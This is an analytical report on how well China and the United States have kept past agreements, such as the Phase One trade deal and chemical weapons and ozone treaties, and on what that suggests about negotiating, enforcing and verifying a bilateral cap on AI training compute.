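In the Phase One trade deal, which Trump and the Chinese vice premier Liu He signed in January 2020, China's main promise was to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at the 2017 rate. American customs records showed whether China kept that promise.

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, concluded in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (2022) that China had bought 57% of what it had promised. The targets were $227.9 billion for 2020 and $274.5 billion for 2021, according to *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022), a summary of his findings in the farming publication The Cattle Range. China bought $288.8 billion over the two years.

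Total promised: 227.9 + 274.5 = $502.4 billion

Two years at the 2017 rate: 502.4 − 200 = $302.4 billion

Shortfall against the 2017 rate: 302.4 − 288.8 = $13.6 billion

So China did not buy a dollar of the extra $200 billion, and fell slightly short of simply repeating 2017.

#### Whether anyone could have met the targets

One good reply from China's defenders is that the targets were never realistic. The negotiators measured the increase from 2017, before the trade war, as the Peterson Institute for International Economics (2020) noted at the time. Purchases had to rise 51% above the 2017 level in the first year and 82% above it in the second. The increases over 2019 had to be even larger, because tariffs had already cut the trade severely by then. Most of the tariffs stayed in place on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be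 a huge, costly* (2022), so Beijing was asking its companies to buy more from a country whose goods it was still taxing.

The other reply is that the pandemic began within weeks of the signing and disrupted trade. It stopped most Chinese tourism to the United States and reduced the number of Chinese students there, and spending by both groups counts as American exports. It also disrupted shipping, and FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal* adds that a shortage of transport held back farm exports. Bown himself concluded that governments should not make deals that an unforeseen event can wreck.

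Neither reply fully explains the shortfall in China's purchases. China's total goods imports were almost 30% higher in 2021 than in 2019, but it bought much of this from countries other than the United States. The results by product also cast doubt on the idea that Beijing can simply order purchases. Farm goods reached about 83% of their target, which fits a market where state trading companies are large buyers. Energy reached only about 37%, although state companies dominate that market too. Either those companies were told to buy less, or they followed prices and nobody made them stop.

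Phase One also included promises to change rules on matters such as patents, food standards and foreign banks. The US Trade Representative reported that China had kept some of these promises but neglected some of the more important ones. This record is a better guide to a cap on computing power than the record on purchases, because a government can more easily forbid a company to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP than make millions of customers want American goods.

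Joe Biden took office halfway through the two years and kept both the agreement and the tariffs, so a change of president did not cause the shortfall. The consequences were mild. Biden's administration never imposed a specific penalty for the shortfall, and the second Trump administration's trade representative did not open an investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended.

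### Two accounts of the same truce

The trade truce of 2025 broke down within three weeks because the two sides disagreed about its terms. In Geneva on 12 May, the United States cut its new tariffs from 145% to 30% and China cut its own from 125% to 10%, for 90 days. China also promised to suspend the other measures it had taken against the United States since early April. American officials understood this to mean that China would quickly license exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, cars and weapons.

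The licences came slowly. On 30 May Trump said that China had "totally violated" the agreement. China replied that the United States had broken it by warning companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips, stopping sales of chip-design software to China and announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas. The short published statement did not settle these disputes, and nobody had the job of settling them. The two governments had to meet again in London in June to decide how to carry out the agreement.

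The same thing happened in the autumn on a larger scale. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Each government presented its own step as routine and the other's as a betrayal. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

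According to the White House, China promised at Busan to buy 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025, and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. China had bought too little by December, and Bessent began to give the end of February as the deadline. In January 2026 he said that China had reached the 12 million tonnes. State-owned traders did most of the buying, although Brazilian beans were cheaper. A few large companies that answer to the government could therefore meet a modest target a few weeks late, even at a loss. The soybean target is much closer than the vast Phase One targets were to what a cap would require of China's telecoms operators.

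Trump halved one of the tariffs on Chinese goods in November 2025, as he had promised. He had imposed it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so the Supreme Court's tariff ruling ended it three months later. China thus got more than its negotiators had obtained, at least until the administration could impose other tariffs. The Court could as easily have struck down something Washington had promised China, if the promise rested on an old statute with uncertain limits.

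### Will, capacity and changes of government

A promise can fail because leaders stop wanting to keep it, because they can't make others keep it, or because new leaders who never wanted it take over. Most of these cases have more than one cause, so the table gives the main one.

| Promise | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| China, ozone treaty | Small factories made CFC-11 for years | Capacity |
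| China, 2015 hacking pledge | Hacking for business secrets continued or resumed | Will |
| China, Phase One purchases | 57% of the target | Capacity, with some doubt about will |
| United States, chemical weapons treaty | Declarations on industry almost three years late | Capacity |
| United States, chemical weapons treaty | A law that lets the president refuse inspections | Will, mostly in Congress |
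| United States, Additional Protocol | More than ten years from signature to entry into force | Capacity, and low priority under two presidents |
| United States, Paris agreement and Iran deal | Withdrawal | Change of government |

The American capacity failures came early, while Congress and the agencies were still writing the rules, and companies largely obeyed once the rules existed. China had its rules in place early, but its capacity failure came years later, in workshops that the rules already covered. A negotiator could therefore read the statutes before the cap began and judge American readiness fairly well, but could judge Chinese readiness only after several years, and only by seeing inside the buildings.

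In none of the Chinese cases did a new government abandon an agreement. Jiang Zemin's government ratified the chemical weapons treaty and brought the Additional Protocol into force, and his successors Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping kept China in both. But continuity of leadership does not guarantee compliance. China's compliance with the hacking pledge weakened under Xi, who had made the pledge himself, while he was consolidating his power.

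The two clearest Chinese cases also differ in who stood to gain. Foam makers profited from CFC-11 and the state did not, so Beijing had every reason to end the breach once foreigners had proved it. Stolen designs helped industries that the state was trying to build, and exposing the theft led to better concealment. A forbidden training run would resemble the design theft if the leadership had ordered it, and the CFC-11 case if a city or a company had done it without the leadership's knowledge. The same distinction applies to the United States, where Congress enforced the chemical weapons ban on companies that had little use for such weapons but reserved the right to refuse inspections at sites that the government cared about.

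Outsiders could measure all of China's shortfalls with data that Beijing did not control: air samples from Korea and Japan, American customs records, and traces that hackers left on American companies' networks. The American delays were on the public record. A government checking whether its rival had kept a compute cap would have no comparable evidence unless the agreement created it.

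## Proposals for an AI agreement that both systems could keep

Several specialists have predicted how an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would fail, and a few have drafted terms meant to prevent that. No such agreement has been tested, so nearly all the predictions rest on analogy. Negotiators can still use them as a list of weak points to check against how the two governments handled nerve gas, refrigerants and bitcoin mines.

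### The argument that only Americans would obey

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, American law would make companies more or less obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China did. They add that China is behind in AI models and chips, so a rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up.

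Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for the claim about obedience, but support it by comparison with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. Soviet cheating is well documented, but the Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched. In the German case, the main problem was that the other governments knew of the violations and did little about them.

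China's record only partly fits the claim. The hacking pledge supports it, because the state wanted the stolen designs. The CFC-11 case counts against it, because officials demolished secret factories after foreigners exposed the breach. American companies mostly obeyed the chemical weapons rules, but only after Congress passed a law.

Dodge and Hochberg also call verification almost impossible, because one model can write both legal documents and fraudulent emails without any change that an inspector could count. That is a good objection to banning particular uses of AI, but the reference cap limits the size of a training run, which depends on chips and time. Dodge and Hochberg think computing power can't be capped either, yet their alternative is to deny it to China, which would mean tracking much the same hardware. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of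 the article that contains these arguments.

### Weak points in China and in Washington

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, has proposed a more ambitious agreement than the reference cap. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Independent national regulators would license large models and could shut down training runs.

China's regulators cannot defy the leadership. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, days after he criticised them in a speech. An agency that follows political direction could just as easily overlook under-reported training runs.

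A second weak point is that local officials might shield a favoured laboratory. During the clean-air plan of 2013–2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

Companies in either country could train several models below the ceiling and combine them, or let a finished model work longer on each answer, which improves the results without counting as training. A cap could cover the first method by counting all the computing that went into a finished model, but it would not limit the second.

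The Chinese leadership's own interest in an agreement could also weaken. While China depends on foreign chips, it has a reason to stay in an agreement that gives it access to them. If it made enough advanced chips of its own, it would lose less by leaving.

Some of these worries have stronger evidence than others. Satellites and automatic monitors have documented false reporting by local officials and power plants, but the merged models are an imagined scenario, and the effect of self-sufficiency in chips is a forecast.

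The United States is arguably the larger obstacle at present. It leads in AI, so it has more to lose from a limit, and its president has said he opposes global regulation of the technology. Central control could even be an advantage in China if the leadership really wanted the cap, because many Chinese technology companies contain a Party committee that could take an instruction directly to the engineers.

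### Talking without signing

Some analysts conclude that the two governments should talk but make no commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, published by the free-market think tank R Street the week before the Beijing summit in May, cites two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships until Japan pulled out in 1934, leaving the others with navies designed around limits their rival no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history.

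Japan's exit from the naval limits and the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention match the two kinds of breach in the earlier worked example, the open exit and the hidden run. But the convention had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence about an agreement that has them. Japan's exit was public, and the naval limits did not expire until the end of 1936, which gave the other parties two years to respond. FLOP is a fair candidate for an AI equivalent of naval tonnage, despite its limits as a measure of capability, though R Street maintains that no equivalent exists.

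In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and preventing accidents. They rule out a binding treaty and even shared norms. Each side would act in "parallel", for its own reasons, and neither would make its safety measures depend on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, in which the two sides negotiated the timing of the announcement but not the policy.

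Such promises are easy to keep because each government already meant to do what it promised. They could not produce the reference cap, which would require governments to stop companies from doing something profitable. The exchanges could still prepare for a cap by settling how to count FLOP or what a training log should contain, but both sides would need to send technical experts. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, but the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to trade.

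MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes a more ambitious view. He wants the talks to aim for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI.

### The strictest draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, have written the most detailed proposal so far. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

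*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement that goes much further than the reference cap.

| Term | Reference cap | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training runs | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models |
| Runs that need approval | None | From 10²² FLOP up to the ban |
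| Clusters to register | Large ones | All above 16 H100-equivalents, within 120 days |
| Research | No limits | Bans on work that makes training more efficient or AI chips better |
| Duration | Ten years | Unlimited, with 12 months' notice to leave |

The 100,000-chip cluster in the worked example would reach the draft's limit in about eight hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, used three times as much computing as the draft would allow. The reference cap leaves open how to count FLOP, but the draft uses either 16-bit equivalents or the operations actually performed, whichever total is higher.

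A two-member council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and either could veto any decision. A country that left would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them, and other members could use sabotage or even military force against a state if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. It is hard to imagine 67 senators or the Politburo accepting these terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist today. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the proposal on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

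The draft covers domestic enforcement only briefly. Each government would have to forbid the banned runs, halt any it discovered, and create or empower an agency with penalties for forbidden research, amending its laws where necessary. The precedents for regulating private companies are nearly all American, including the 1998 chemical weapons law and the Clean Air Act. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington could use eminent domain, its power to take private property with compensation, to move chips into monitored buildings. They don't explain how Beijing would get a reluctant province to do the same.

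### Domestic law before the clock starts

The order of events matters because of the 120-day deadline for registering clusters. American rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention came 32 months after the treaty took effect. At that pace, Beijing could finish its register before any American agency had the power to start one.

Negotiators could avoid this by delaying the cap until both countries had published binding rules for companies and funded an agency to enforce them. In the earlier example, the ten years would then begin in January 2030, when the company in Virginia had to comply, so China would not spend two years complying alone. Washington could also insist that Beijing's package include a Central Military Commission order covering the army's clusters.

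Under this condition, either government could block the cap indefinitely by never finishing its rules. If the signatures lapsed after a deadline, the failure would at least be public. The condition also would not stop a leadership from passing good rules and later exempting a favoured laboratory.

### Steps that lapse if the other side stops

Negotiators could make each step depend on the last, instead of following the Brookings commentary's recommendation of parallel steps. Both countries might first register clusters above 10,000 chips, then give notice of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and accept the ceiling only after inspectors had checked the registers. If either country stopped complying, the other's duties would end after a short period for explanations.

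Congress could write the implementing law so that the limits on American companies would end without another vote if China broke the agreement. This would make retaliation more certain, which matters most if China withdraws openly. The prospect of the limits ending would also worry Beijing more than Washington, because American companies could use their lead in computing speed to train larger models quickly.

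False alarms are the main danger. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly reporting a serious breach, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the agreement lapsed automatically after such a report, a single false alarm would end it. A 60-day suspension, during which both sides examined the evidence, would be safer. But a dishonest government could finish a 33-day run in that time, so inspectors would have to stay in the buildings throughout.

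### Short terms that can be renewed

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years into a cap, 10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁷ at the start. To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to cut the ceiling to a third of its level every year, and it would fall from 10²⁶ to MIRI's 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

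Two-year terms would let the governments adjust the cap, as the coffee exporters did with their quotas, but any renewal could fail. Five two-year terms need four renewals, and if each had an 80% chance of success, the cap would have a 41% chance of lasting the full ten years (0.8⁴). The risk would come mainly from the American side if the Senate or the full Congress had to vote each time, since China's leaders can renew whenever they like.

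A better arrangement might be a ten-year statute that let the president agree on new ceilings with China within a range Congress had set. The MIRI draft is similar, though it has no end date. A technical body could change its thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both governments approved it. Companies would lobby hard against any reduction in the ceilings.

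### Inspectors who bypass local officials

In China, central inspection teams are the remedy with the most evidence, which comes from the clean-air and CFC-11 campaigns. Under a compute cap, the teams would have to be permanent.

The number of sites would be manageable. Around 9,000 chips of the kind in the worked example could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. ChinaTalk's estimate implies about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, enough for at most 200 clusters of that size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and at that ratio Beijing would need about 400 inspectors. By the same calculation, the five big American companies would have at most about 1,550 sites, which would need 3,100 inspectors. The real numbers would be far lower in both countries because many clusters are much larger.

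Foreign observers could join these teams under the label of technical assistance, supplying equipment and training to local operators. The treaty would then not have to state that the United States distrusts local Chinese officials. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work alongside Chinese officials at civil nuclear sites, although China has accepted far less inspection than the agency's model rules call for.

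Central government teams solve the problem of a city disobeying Beijing. But they answer to the same leadership that might order a forbidden training run, so on their own they would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

### Checks that work without trust

The last remedy is verification good enough that neither government has to trust the other's political system. The MIRI draft would give both governments everything its inspectors collected and let each gather its own intelligence. It would also offer asylum to people who reported breaches and require their own country to protect them. That requirement is a lot to expect of the Chinese system, and American classified laboratories would be unlikely to welcome it either.

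The draft's rule for surprise inspections has a serious flaw: China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own buildings. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the council agreed by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote against it. On a council of two, that rule would let either government insist on an inspection. Congress would have to leave out the president's right to refuse inspections, which it put into the 1998 law.

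Imperfect verification can deter cheating. In the earlier example, a chance of exposure above 50% would deter the leaders in both systems from a secret run. Three independent methods that each had a 25% chance of catching a run would together catch it 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). However, methods are rarely fully independent. For example, inspectors do not visit a site that is missing from the register.

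### How ready the methods are

Finding large clusters is the most advanced part of verification. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their buildings, heat and power lines. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They base these estimates on informed judgment and report no trial. Because clusters could be hidden where heavy power use looks normal, they suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter.

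The reference cap is much easier to check than the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, because the sites that could break the cap within a year are about as large as the ones the treaty's drafters expect intelligence services to find. Checking the 16-chip limit would require a search for racks of equipment worth about $500,000. The appendix on finding chips allows two years for this search, but the draft treaty requires it within 120 days.

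Methods for checking what the chips are doing are much less developed. Inspectors could start with cameras, power readings and network cables slow enough to make large-scale training impractical while still letting a cluster run a finished model. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results matched. All of these checks require people on site. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips could reliably report their own activity, because their owners could probably tamper with them.

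They rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that chips able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Less secure versions might take months. Installing the secure chips in data centres would take another one to two years if engineers could modify existing chips, or about four if manufacturers had to replace them, for a total of three to nine years. If development began on the day a ten-year cap took effect, the secure chips could arrive as late as its final year.
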